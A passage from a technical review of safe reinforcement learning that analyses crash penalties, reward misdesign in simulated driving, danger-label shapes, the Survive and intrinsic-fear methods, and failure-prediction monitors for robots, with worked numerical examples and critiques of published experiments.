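or −r_min, if that is larger. D, the diameter, is the longest average time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end it. C, which here stands for controllability and not for a cost, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending. For any two policies, they take the difference in that chance in the state where it is greatest, and C is the smallest such difference.

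If parking ends the episode safely and the crash comes after 100 steps, the running example has D = 100 and C = 1. The formula gives a penalty of 100, equal to the reward the car collects before crashing. If chance decided half of the outcomes, C would be 0.5 and the penalty 200. The agent would risk the penalty whatever it did, so a larger penalty would be needed to influence its choice as much.

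Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any penalty above this value is sufficient. A smaller penalty can also be sufficient, although they state that it always leaves the best policy unsafe, whatever the other rewards. For example, in a deterministic grid where each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal, three moves away, gives 1, the formula gives a minimum penalty of 3.3. Yet the agent would head for the goal even if the unsafe squares carried no extra penalty.

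Calculating D and C would require knowledge of every policy, so the practical algorithm estimates the penalty from the agent's own value function. It records the highest and lowest values so far and uses their difference as the penalty, which treats C as 1. If the environment is partly random, each accident lowers the lowest value and increases the next penalty.

The team first tested this on a small grid with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When the team made the environment more random, the algorithm learned a larger penalty.

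A harder test used a simulated robot that had to reach a series of goals without touching any hazards. A collision ended the episode and gave a reward of −1. Over ten training runs, an ordinary algorithm and two designed to respect safety limits achieved high returns but collided often. Replacing the −1 with the learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered returns, and the robot took wide detours. The method also cannot distinguish a minor collision from a serious one.

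A hand-picked penalty can work better in some training runs than in others. In the two-pillar task that Hao studied, the higher collision penalty of 10 reduced collisions from 6.5% to 1.0% at the training radius, but only 3 of the 10 training runs produced an arm that kept more than 20 millimetres away. Hao tested nothing above 10 and cautions that a very large penalty might outweigh the reward for reaching the target.

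### When every policy carries some risk

On a real road, even the best driver has some chance of crashing. Suppose the car earns 1 per step and each step has a probability p of ending in a crash with penalty P. The value V of driving satisfies

V = 1 − pP + γ(1 − p)V

which gives V = (1 − pP) / (1 − γ(1 − p)). The denominator is positive, so driving is better than parking whenever P is below 1/p, whatever the discount factor. If the car should refuse to drive unless it crashes less than once in a million steps, the penalty must be a million.

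Such a penalty makes learning very noisy. The variance of the reward on a single step is p(1 − p)P², which is about 1/p when P = 1/p. For p = one in a million, the standard deviation is about 1,000, while the reward for an ordinary step is 1. To estimate the average reward to within about 0.1, the agent needs around 100/p steps, or 100 million, during which it would crash about 100 times.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, apply the same reasoning to whole manoeuvres. They consider a car learning to overtake, whose total reward is −r if it has an accident and between −1 and 1 otherwise. An accident with probability p lowers the average reward by only pr. Unless r is much larger than 1/p, the agent may prefer reckless overtaking, because that succeeds more often than a cautious approach.

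If the probability p of an accident is one in a billion, the crash penalty r must be far more than a billion. The variance of the total reward then grows as pr², and the agent needs on average at least 1/p attempts to have one accident. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, a standard way to reduce variance, does not help because the baseline becomes just as hard to estimate.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from outside the learning process. In their design, the learned policy sets only the car's goals, such as its speed, lane position and which vehicles to let through. A conventional planner then selects a path, rejecting any that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle's predicted position. The car no longer has to learn from rare accidents, but its safety depends on those predictions.

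Their argument is strongest when the agent must choose between taking a risk and giving up the task. If it can also drive more carefully, a much smaller penalty may be enough. Suppose fast driving earns 1 per step and crashes once in 1,000 steps, while careful driving earns 0.9 and crashes once in 10,000. With γ = 0.99, careful driving beats fast driving once the penalty exceeds about 23, since a crash also ends the car's future rewards. Careful driving also beats parking, which earns nothing, until the penalty reaches 9,000. Any penalty between those values makes careful driving the best choice, although the agent still needs to experience enough crashes to tell the two risks apart.

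A penalty is a poor way to set an exact crash rate. Massiani and colleagues give an example with one safe action and one unsafe action that earns a reward but leads to failure. The designer allows a small amount of risk, so the best permitted policy takes the unsafe action 10% of the time. The agent always takes the unsafe action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10 the two actions are worth the same, so the 10% policy does no better than any other.

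Thomas and colleagues run into a related difficulty when they sketch an extension of their bound to random environments. They call an action irrecoverable if the agent will later crash with probability at least p, even under the best policy. They assume that after such an action the crash comes within H steps with probability at least q. With positive rewards, their derivation works only if qγᴴ is greater than p, but they note that q cannot be greater than p, so no penalty can satisfy the conditions. An action with a risk just below p and one with a risk just above it incur almost the same expected penalty, so the other rewards can still determine which one the agent prefers.

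### The crash rates that published penalties accept

A crash penalty implies a crash rate at which driving and parking are equally good, so a published reward function shows how much risk its designers accepted, intentionally or not. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out this crash rate for studies that trained simulated cars. They examined ten reward functions in detail and could calculate the relevant returns for nine.

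They first compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. One of these, from the 2017 paper that introduced the widely used driving simulator CARLA, gave the car 1 point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for a collision with total damage. On a 1-kilometre route, parking earned 0 points, a crash halfway about 501 and a successful journey 1,003, so crashing lowered the return almost entirely by cutting the journey short.

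For the other two reward functions, Knox and colleagues calculated the share of successful journeys, p, at which driving and parking are equally good:

return when parked = p × return for success + (1 − p) × return for a crash

They then converted this share into a distance per collision, counting half a journey for each crash:

distance per collision = [p / (1 − p) + 0.5] × length of the route

One of the two, for a car crossing an intersection, gave −0.01 per time step, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. The returns were −1 for staying put until time ran out, 0.8 for success and −10.1 for a crash, which makes p about 0.835. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than staying put as long as the car crosses safely a little more than five times for every crash. On a 20-metre route, that is about one collision every 110 metres.

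The strictest of the nine reward functions allowed about one collision per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. These figures rest on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where a crash harms nobody. But the gap is far too large for different assumptions to close. With a reward of 1 per metre, the crash penalty would have to be about two million to hold a car even to the drunk teenagers' collision rate.

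One reason to choose a smaller penalty is that an agent early in training crashes so often that a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this but argue that the final reward function should express the risk people would tolerate on the road. The designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty gradually as the agent improves. In practice, however, all eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

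## The negative-avoidance function: spreading blame over the steps before a crash

A crash penalty falls on a single step, and the learning algorithm must then slowly propagate it back to the decision that caused the crash. A designer can avoid this by assigning blame to the earlier steps directly. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Survival-oriented reinforcement learning model*, did this for a simulated racing car. When an episode ended early, their program gave every state-action pair in it a danger label, high for the last few steps and close to zero for the rest. A neural network then learned to predict these labels.

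Ye and colleagues call the network's output the negative-avoidance function, D(s,a). It is a score from 0 to 1 for how close a state-action pair came to an early termination. In their model, a policy that lasts until the step limit counts as better than one that earns more reward and then crashes.

The negative-avoidance function was also meant to free agents from local optima. A policy is at a local optimum if no small change improves it, even though a very different policy would do much better. For example, an agent driving a car may have learned to accelerate hard and crash at the first bend. If driving slightly slower leads to the same crash with less reward beforehand, the agent won't gradually learn to slow down.

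### A switch on the car's actions

The negative-avoidance function works alongside an ordinary learning algorithm. Ye and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which handles continuous actions such as steering angles. DDPG trains one network to choose an action and another to estimate that action's Q-value, then adjusts the first network so that its actions get higher estimates. The agent adds random noise to its actions to keep exploring.

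With the negative-avoidance function added, each step of training runs as follows:

1. DDPG proposes an action a for the current state, including the noise.
2. The program computes D for the previous state and action, and compares it with the reward from that step.
3. If D is larger, the car carries out the opposite action, −a. Otherwise it carries out a.
4. DDPG trains on the result, using the ordinary reward.
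5. If the episode has ended early, the program labels its state-action pairs and trains D on them by supervised learning, which means fitting a network to known answers.

D therefore acts as a switch. Unlike a crash penalty, it does not reduce the reward. In the running example, driving for 10 steps and then crashing is still worth 9.6 and parking is still worth 0, so DDPG's own estimates remain higher for crashing than for parking.

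The switch changes the agent's experience by making the car try actions that its policy would not have chosen, and DDPG can learn them if they turn out well. Ye and colleagues argue that a policy stuck at a local optimum keeps choosing actions that lead back to it, so the opposite action should lead away. They leave the choice of avoidance action to the designer, because it depends on the task.

Reversal makes sense for steering, where it turns left into right. If throttle and brake share one scale, it also turns acceleration into braking. But reversing the steering doesn't help a car heading straight for a wall, because its steering angle is zero and stays zero when reversed.

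The switch also reacts one step late, because the previous action's score determines what happens to the next action. This does little harm while consecutive actions are similar, but if the policy has just corrected its steering, the switch can undo the correction.

### The shape of the label

In the main experiment, the label for step i of an episode that ended at step n was

label = exp(−(n − i)² / (2σ²)), with σ = min(20, n/5)

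This is one side of a bell curve that peaks at the crash. Ye and colleagues chose the shape for convenience. The width σ is 20 steps in episodes of 100 steps or more, and a fifth of the episode in shorter ones. If the car crashes after 200 steps, the pair 20 steps before the end gets a label of 0.61 and the pair 40 steps before gets 0.14. If it crashes after 50 steps, the pairs 10 and 20 steps before the end get those same labels.

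The first step always lies at least five widths before the crash, so its label is below 0.00001. Ye and colleagues intended this because they assume that an episode starts out safe. The running example breaks that assumption, because the car makes its only real decision, whether to park or drive on, at the start. That decision receives almost no blame, and nearly all of it falls on later steps, where the car no longer has a choice.

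Moazami and Doerschuk (2020), in *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used a function with a different shape. They do not cite the earlier work and seem to have reached the idea independently. Their algorithm, Survive, labels states instead of state-action pairs. A state k steps before the end gets the label γᵏ if it lies within the last H_r steps, and 0 otherwise. The designer sets H_r, the reverse horizon.

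A flat label is even simpler: every step within a window before the crash gets a 1, and every earlier step gets a 0. Lipton and colleagues label steps this way, with their fear radius as the window. The table compares the three shapes for a crash after 200 steps. The flat label covers the last fifth of the episode, and the geometric one uses an illustrative factor of 0.95 and a window of at least 60 steps.

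| Steps before the crash | Bell curve | Flat | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 60 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |

Going back from the crash, the bell curve stays close to 1 for a few steps and then drops quickly, whereas the geometric label drops fastest right next to the crash. Only the flat label depends on the length of the episode, and in a 1,000-step episode it would cover 200 steps.

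Only the geometric label is directly related to the return. A crash penalty of 1 that comes k steps later lowers the return by γᵏ, which equals the label. The label's average over many episodes would estimate the expected discounted crash penalty under the current policy if successful episodes counted as 0 and there were no cut-off at H_r.

### Lane keeping in a racing simulator

Ye and colleagues tested their method in TORCS, an open-source racing game that researchers often use as a driving simulator. The agent received sensor readings, including the car's position on the track and its distance to obstacles, and controlled the steering, throttle and brake. An episode ended if the car hit something or got stuck. The reward at each step was the car's speed multiplied by the cosine of the angle between its heading and the track, so only progress along the track counted.

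Plain DDPG took between 1,000 and more than 2,000 episodes to converge. With the negative-avoidance function it took about 600, but individual runs differed from this by up to 400, so the slowest took about as long as the fastest run of plain DDPG.

The team repeated the comparison with a second reward that levelled off at 70 as the car went faster. Plain DDPG got stuck at a local optimum and did not escape. The agents with the switch also got stuck but later recovered. Ye and colleagues conclude that their method learns faster and is not sensitive to the reward function.

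The evidence for this is thin. Ye and colleagues trained each algorithm several times but published only four selected comparisons, two for each reward. The curves show the highest total reward achieved, and an agent can reach a high maximum while still crashing in many episodes. The team reports no crash rates, so the results do not show that the car survived more often, which was the stated priority.

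A second problem is the comparison between danger and reward. D is never greater than 1, but the reward is a speed. Ordinary speeds were probably in the tens, because the second reward levels off at 70. Ye and colleagues describe no rescaling. A car moving along the track at a speed of 50 would then keep its chosen action even if D were 1. The switch could operate only when the car was barely moving, pointing across the track or facing backwards.

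That might still explain the faster learning. Getting stuck ended the episode, so the steps before it had high danger labels and rewards close to zero, the conditions that trigger a reversal. The switch may have helped mainly by freeing cars that had stopped, with little effect on cars about to crash at speed. An agent that reversed its actions whenever its reward fell below 1 would have been a useful comparison, since it needs no danger score.

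The scale of the reward also weakens the claim that the method is insensitive to the reward function. At a forward speed of 70, the first reward is 70 and the second is about 53. At a speed of 1, they differ by less than 0.01%. The switch can operate only in that low range, so it would have behaved almost identically under both rewards.

Changing the units of reward would have been a harder test. Dividing every reward by 100 leaves the best policy of an ordinary learning problem unchanged, but here it would allow reversals at speeds of up to 100. The reward scale can also keep the switch from ever operating. In the running example, this happens because the car earns exactly 1 per step, so D never exceeds the reward. If the car earned 0.5 per step and crashed after 100 steps or more, a perfectly fitted D would trigger the switch for about the last 23 steps.

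Ye and colleagues also tried two other danger labels, each confined to the last fifth of the episode. The agents again converged quickly, and the team concludes that the label's design hardly matters. But all of their labels put the blame close to the end, so they did not test a window that was much too long or much too short. The exact value of D would also have made little difference if reversals occurred mainly when the reward was close to zero.

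### Surviving without a reward

Survive avoids the mismatch between danger and reward by leaving out the reward. Moazami and Doerschuk designed it for tasks where the only objective is to stay alive. Model-based learners usually train one model to predict the next state and another to predict the reward. Survive replaces the reward model with a map of danger. Reward models are hard to learn where rewards change abruptly between neighbouring states, as they do at the edge of a crash.

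The algorithm trains a separate network for each action to predict the state that would follow. Another network, D, scores the danger of each predicted state. The agent takes the action whose predicted state has the lowest score, except when it occasionally acts at random to explore. Every state counts as safe until a failure indicates that it may be dangerous.

After each failure, the program trains D on the last H_r states and on an equal number of randomly chosen earlier states from the same episode, which it labels 0. This balance keeps uneventful steps from outnumbering the few dangerous ones and concentrates training on the moments that matter. Moazami and Doerschuk illustrate this with the video game Pong, where a player can move freely while the ball is travelling away but must act in time for its return.

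CartPole is a standard problem in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The attempt fails if the pole tilts by 15 degrees or the cart moves 2.4 units from the centre. Survive needed far fewer steps to learn CartPole than standard algorithms such as DQN, and its average reward was higher and steadier.

As one would expect, danger on the learned map is lowest when the cart is near the centre, the pole is upright and neither is moving. The safe region is stretched along the cart-position axis because the pole can balance almost anywhere on the track. It is also lopsided, which Moazami and Doerschuk take as a sign that the agent mastered the task without encountering every kind of failure.

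CartPole suits the method unusually well because every step of survival earns the same reward and the danger grows steadily as the pole tilts. The comparison also favours Survive because, unlike the other algorithms, it learned to predict the next state. Comparing Survive with a model-based learner that used an ordinary reward model would have shown how much the danger map contributed.

Moazami and Doerschuk state that the method works only for tasks that an agent can win by staying alive. In the running example, a Survive agent would have no reason to take a safe road that earns 0.5 per step instead of parking, since neither leads to a crash.

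The reverse horizon also matters because Survive's predictive model looks only one step ahead, so any earlier warning has to come from D. A car that needs 25 steps to stop gains little from labels that cover only the last 10 steps before a crash, because by the time it reaches a state with a high score, it can no longer brake in time.

### Blame by the clock

All these labels depend only on how long before the end a step occurred, not on what the agent did at that step or whether it made the crash more or less likely.

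In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a pedestrian and needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 26 metres away and does not brake for three steps, it is 20 metres away when it finally brakes as hard as it can, and it hits the pedestrian 14 steps later. The fatal mistake was not braking at 26 metres, because after that step the car could no longer stop in time.

In an episode of at least 100 steps, the bell curve gives that mistake a label of 0.70, the first braking step 0.78 and the last one more than 0.99. Braking was right because it reduced the impact speed, yet it receives more blame than the delay that caused the crash. The geometric label also puts more blame on braking than on the delay, while the flat label assigns equal blame to every step in its window.

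Reversing the action can make this worse. Suppose the designer rescales the reward to run from 0 to 1, so that the car earns 1 at full speed and less as it slows down. During braking, the danger label rises while the reward falls. If D matches the labels exactly and the car meets the same situation again, D exceeds the reward after the fourth braking step, and the reversal makes the car accelerate instead of brake.

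Including successful episodes in the training data can correct some of the wrongly assigned blame in a danger score. A network trained on conflicting labels for the same state-action pair learns to predict a value near their average. If a car brakes correctly in ten similar episodes and crashes in one, 20 steps after braking, nine labels of 0 and one of 0.61 average about 0.06. In Survive, however, every label comes from a failed episode, so later successes in the same states don't lower the score.

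Averaging does not help in an irrecoverable state, because a crash always follows even correct braking. Separating the mistake from the attempt to limit its effects requires comparing actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) estimates the probability that a state-action pair leads to an unsafe state, regardless of how far the pair is from the end of the episode.

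Clock-based labels can also be wrong if a program confuses truncation with termination. The bell curve depends only on when the episode ended, so applying it after a time limit would label the last steps of a perfect drive as dangerous.

### What later researchers took up

The survival-oriented model has had little direct influence. Ye and colleagues' paper has eight citations in the Scopus database, according to the Australian National University's record. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a survey, briefly describes the model and repeats the claim that it is not sensitive to the reward function, without testing it again.

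*Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) compares the negative-avoidance function to a hazard function, which in medical statistics gives the risk of dying at a particular moment for patients who have survived until then. The resemblance is limited because a hazard is estimated from survivors as well as deaths, while D is fitted to a countdown that the designer chose. The clinical method also prioritises survival but otherwise differs significantly.

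The question of how to label the steps before a failure has come up again in work on robot monitors, programs that watch a robot and raise an alarm when it seems likely to fail. These monitors do not train the robot's policy, so their results show how well a label supports prediction, but not whether it would improve learning.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trained such a monitor on camera images from simulated robot arms. Every step of a successful attempt was labelled 0, while the labels in a failed attempt rose linearly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In a 200-step failure, the label would be about 0.90 at 20 steps before the end and 0.80 at 40 steps before, so this method spreads blame much further back than the bell curve does.

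The team compared the ramp with a flat label of 1 throughout every failed attempt. They scored the monitors on a scale that rewards early alarms and penalises false ones. Over three training runs, the ramp raised the average score from 0.465 to 0.671. It also moved the first alarm from an average of 95% of the way through a failed attempt to 45%, counting a missed failure as 100%.

The ramp also improved the score of a second type of monitor, from 0.498 to 0.622. But it lowered that monitor's accuracy in classifying attempts, regardless of when the alarms came, from 0.797 to 0.687. The better label therefore depends on how much an early warning is worth. These results count against the idea that the shape of a danger label hardly matters, although the flat label here covered entire episodes, which Ye and colleagues never tried.

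The end of an episode can also be a poor point to count back from, because a robot may drop an object early and then continue for hundreds of steps before the attempt ends. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI model to find the moment in each video when the robot's mistake became apparent. They then trained the same monitor with four different labels for failed attempts, always labelling successful attempts 0.

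The next table gives the results for simulated tasks that required a skill absent from the monitor's training data. The score reflects the share of failures that the monitor caught at or before the mistake, averaged over false-alarm rates of up to 40%. A perfect monitor would score 100.

| Steps labelled as dangerous | Score |
|---|---|
| Every step before the mistake, with later steps left out | 39.0 |
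| A short window before the mistake, with later steps left out | 25.5 |
| Every step of the failed attempt | 21.6 |
| A short window before the mistake and every step after it | 17.0 |

Including the steps after the mistake made the monitor perform worse, presumably because it learned to recognise failures that had already happened. More surprisingly, labelling only a short window before the mistake also did much worse than labelling every step that led up to it. But on new tasks that used familiar skills, the two did almost equally well, at 39.9 and 40.2. The four labels differed much less on an older and smaller set of tasks.

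The longer label benefits here from successful episodes in the training data, which it would not have in Survive. Many early steps look the same in successful and failed attempts, so the successful attempts lower the danger scores of those steps. Without them, labelling every step before a failure as dangerous would make the whole task look dangerous.

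## Danger models and memories built from earlier failures

An agent can learn from danger labels only while there are crashes to label, and a neural network can forget early crashes once crashes become rare. Several methods therefore store past failures separately. Many of them also train a danger model, which predicts coming failure, and subtract its output from the agent's reward. Old crashes then continue to influence the policy after they have disappeared from the ordinary data.

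### How an agent forgets its crashes

If a replay buffer holds only the last million steps, it contains no crashes once the agent has driven a million steps without one. Nothing in the data then keeps down the estimated value of steering into a wall. As the network trains on other steps, this estimate can drift upwards until the agent steers into the wall again. The new crash enters the buffer, the estimate falls, and the cycle starts over.

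Lipton and colleagues point out that a larger buffer only delays this. Even if the agent samples evenly from all its past experience, the share of crashes shrinks towards zero as it keeps surviving.

A heavier penalty doesn't solve the problem either. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play the video game Pong and counted it as a catastrophe if the paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. The penalty exceeded the highest return by 46 points, so entering that zone could never be worthwhile. The agents learned to avoid it most of the time, but their catastrophe rate did not seem to be approaching zero.

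The two likely explanations were that the agent, which chose its actions partly at random, had picked a catastrophic one by chance, and that further training had overwritten what it had learned. To find out which was right, the team had a separate program block catastrophic actions and counted how often a trained agent attempted one. The table gives the attempts per episode.

| How the agent chose its actions | Learning continued | Learning switched off |
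|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

Attempts at catastrophic actions became rarer only when learning stopped. Removing the randomness alone made them more frequent, probably because an agent that always takes its top-ranked action will keep repeating a catastrophic action while it ranks first. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The algorithm used no replay buffer, so forgetting also occurs without DQN's way of storing data.

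One possible remedy for repeated crashes is to give the agent more of them to learn from. Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, trained a simulated car to reach a target without hitting the boundary or a randomly moving opponent. The car still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps. They saved the starting state of each episode that ended in a negative reward and began some later episodes from these states. The car drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve.

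Lipton and colleagues tried a more direct method, training a DQN on its stored catastrophes more often than on other steps. It did no better than the plain DQN, probably because replaying a catastrophe corrects only the value estimate for the last action before it. The estimates for earlier actions still depend on bootstrapping through states that have also become rare in the data.

### Intrinsic fear

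The method that Lipton and colleagues propose instead, intrinsic fear, gives the agent a second network with its own data. The designer has to supply only a test that recognises a catastrophe once it has happened. The second network, the fear model F, takes a state and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a catastrophe is within the fear radius, a fixed number of steps. Training runs as follows:

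1. The DQN chooses an action, and the program stores the step in the ordinary replay buffer.
2. When a catastrophe occurs, the program copies the states within the fear radius before it into a danger buffer. States that the agent has left behind by more than the fear radius without a catastrophe go into a safe buffer.
3. The fear model trains on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with label 0.
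4. The DQN trains on ordinary steps, but with a reduced target.

With the discount factor included, which Lipton and colleagues leave out of their version, the target is

target = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. If the catastrophe ends the episode, the target is r − λ. The danger buffer keeps every state it receives, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. The fear model therefore continues to train on the agent's earliest crashes.

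An untrained fear model gives arbitrary scores, which a large fear factor λ would turn into large arbitrary penalties. Lipton and colleagues therefore raised λ gradually from 0 to its full value, and found that this made training with a large λ more stable.

The half-and-half batches ensure that the fear model learns from rare crashes, but they also mean that F is not a true probability. Suppose danger states make up 1% of all stored states, and the agent has crashed after one visit in 100 to a particular state. That state appears equally often in both halves of the batch, so the fear model learns to score it 0.5. If safe driving elsewhere makes the safe buffer ten times as large, the score rises to about 0.91, although the state is no more dangerous than before.

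Penalties spread over several steps can each be much smaller than a single crash penalty. In the running example, a car that would crash after 100 steps parks only if the crash penalty exceeds 173. If a perfect fear model subtracted λ on each of the last 20 steps before the crash, a λ above about 7.8 would be enough to make the car park.

### Choosing the fear radius

Lipton and colleagues designed a small game, Adventure Seeker, to provoke forgetting. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and the episode ends if the player falls off either end. On each step, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, with random noise of similar size, and earns a reward equal to its position, so the reward rises all the way to the right-hand edge.

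A plain DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with more training it collapsed into always moving right. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, phased in over 1,000 steps, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs. Five steps of warning are enough here because the agent can turn round. Those steps cover only about a twentieth of the hill, so keeping clear of the edge reduces the reward only slightly.

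The radius mattered more in Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task on which Moazami and Doerschuk tested Survive. With a short radius, some agents kept the pole up for millions of steps while others dropped it repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model flagged only the last 5 moves before a failure, too late for the agent to save the pole. In the better runs, it often output scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which Lipton and colleagues think gave the DQN a richer signal. They settled on a radius of 20, and the agents then far outperformed plain DQNs.

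If the radius is too short, the warnings come too late to act on, as with Survive's reverse horizon. The fear penalty is then just a somewhat earlier crash penalty, and the agent still has to learn by bootstrapping which decision led to the penalty.

Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, and counted each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, the player scores only by getting a chicken across a busy road. A plain DQN that explored at random never scored in a few thousand episodes, while the agents with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. The fear penalty helped by giving feedback in a game with almost no rewards. Forgetting had little to do with this result, since the plain DQN had not yet learned anything worth keeping.

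In Seaquest, a diving game, intrinsic fear raised the score but left the catastrophe rate about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to trade lives for points because this raised its total reward. This is plausible because the penalty is small. With a radius of 5 and a factor of 0.5, it deducts only about 3 points per lost life. DQN programs commonly count each scoring event as 1 point, so a few extra fish can offset the penalty for a risky manoeuvre.

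### How much reward fear can cost

A penalty for danger changes the agent's objective, so it could also change the best policy. The theory of reward shaping that preserves the best policy does not cover this fear penalty, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose. They assume rewards lie between 0 and 1 and measure a policy by its average reward, which is (1 − γ) times its return. If an optimal policy visits danger states with probability at most ε, an agent that learns the best policy under the fear penalty loses at most λε of average reward.

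The proof takes three steps:

- Under the fear penalty, the original best policy loses at most λ for the share ε of its time in danger states, so its score falls by at most λε.
- The best policy under the fear penalty scores at least as high as that, by definition.
- Its average reward without the penalty is no lower than its score, because fear only subtracts.

With ε = 0.01, the largest possible loss is 0.005 for the Atari setting of λ = 0.5 and 0.4 for the Adventure Seeker setting of λ = 40, on a scale where no policy can earn more than 1. Once ε reaches 0.025, the bound for λ = 40 is 1, which excludes no possible loss. The theorem limits only the loss of reward and does not guarantee fewer crashes. Its bound is tightest when λ is so small that fear hardly affects the policy.

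The premise fails wherever good performance requires staying close to danger, as on the two-lane road with oncoming traffic. Lipton and colleagues describe a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave. It might spend most of its working time within a few steps of cutting someone. If ε were 0.8, even λ = 0.5 would allow a loss of 0.4.

Graded warnings weaken the guarantee further. The same proof works with ε replaced by the average fear score along the optimal policy, so the score matters even in states that nobody would call dangerous. If the fear model gives every ordinary state a score of 0.1, the bound is 0.05 for λ = 0.5 and a meaningless 4 for λ = 40. The more successful Cart-Pole runs produced scores of this size.

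A further theorem concerns fear models that make mistakes. Apart from constant factors, the loss of average reward is at most

λ × (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_plan) × (VC + log(1/δ)) / N + (γ − γ_plan)/(1 − γ_plan)

Here N is the number of training examples, VC measures how flexible the fear model is, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent may plan with a discount factor γ_plan smaller than the true discount factor γ, which reduces the effect of errors in the fear model. If γ_plan = γ, the last term vanishes and the loss shrinks towards zero as N grows.

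The constants make this reassurance weak in practice. The proof multiplies the error term by 3,200, so with λ = 0.5 and VC = 1,000 the bound falls below 1 only after more than 1.6 million examples. Planning over a shorter horizon helps little, because reducing γ_plan from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the first term but raises the last by 0.5. The proof also assumes that the examples come from states the final policy visits, whereas in training they come from states visited by earlier policies. Lipton and colleagues add a term for this mismatch in an appendix.

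### Which failures to keep

Later danger models still store failures separately. Ju and colleagues, who predict falls in four-legged robots, keep safe steps in one buffer and steps that lead to or contain a violation in another. Without this separation, they argue, the predictor would fit the current stage of training, forget earlier kinds of failure and miss more of the dangerous cases. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) splits its buffer for the same reason and uses the predicted probability of catastrophe as a penalty. A larger penalty made the policy safer and more conservative, but training less likely to converge.

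Extra crash data can help a danger model even though it did not help Lipton and colleagues' DQN, because the two networks have different targets. The danger model learns whether a stored state preceded a crash, which is a fixed fact, so it can go on learning from that state indefinitely. The target for a Q-value depends on the agent's current estimates for later states, and these may be wrong by the time the agent replays the crash.

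Old failures can also mislead the agent. A beginner may crash from a position that a competent driver handles easily, and a permanent danger buffer keeps that position's fear score raised unless enough safe visits outweigh it. For algorithms that learn only from their current policy's experience, *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) therefore discards examples from older policies. It labels each state with the number of steps until the agent reached an unsafe state, and trains a network to predict the distribution of these numbers. The agent receives this prediction as part of its state description. Discarding old examples keeps the predictions relevant to the agent's current behaviour, but brings back the risk of forgetting.

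A more recent driving method replaces the fixed fear factor, λ, with one that adjusts itself. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, train a group of networks to predict the next state and the probability of a safety violation. Fear is a weighted average of that probability and the networks' uncertainty, so an unfamiliar situation can raise it even if nothing similar has led to a crash. The program increases λ while average fear is above a target and reduces it while average fear is below, so the designer does not have to choose between values such as 0.5 and 40.

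Hu and colleagues tested SAGE on 100 unseen scenarios from recorded traffic, altered so that other vehicles behaved more dangerously. It collided in 13.2% of them, compared with 29.0% for an earlier fear-based method and 43.8% for plain soft actor-critic. Its average speed was only about 5% lower than that of soft actor-critic, so its lower collision rate did not come from driving very slowly. But SAGE also hands control to an expert policy when fear passes a threshold, and then trains on the expert's actions. The comparison does not separate the effect of this help from that of fear. Hu and colleagues warn that fear may be badly calibrated when sensors fail or a scene is highly unusual, which would make the handover late or unnecessary.

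SAGE also gives a crash penalty, which must be larger because of the fear penalty. Hu and colleagues adapt Thomas and colleagues' bound by adding λ/γᴴ to the single penalty. Their derivation subtracts fear only once, but their learning target subtracts it on every step. A car that drives safely forever through places with high fear scores therefore keeps incurring the fear penalty, while a crash ends it. If the fear score can range from 0 to 1, the added term should be λ / (γᴴ(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99, H = 10, λ = 1 and rewards from 0 to 1, this raises the required penalty from about 12 to about 121.

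### Fear of dangers that the agent has not met

All of these danger models learn from failures during training, which is a serious drawback if each failure destroys a robot. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) takes inspiration from children, who learn to fear a hot stove from a parent's warning without touching it. The designer stages a few examples of dangerous behaviour, and a network with an external memory stores them.

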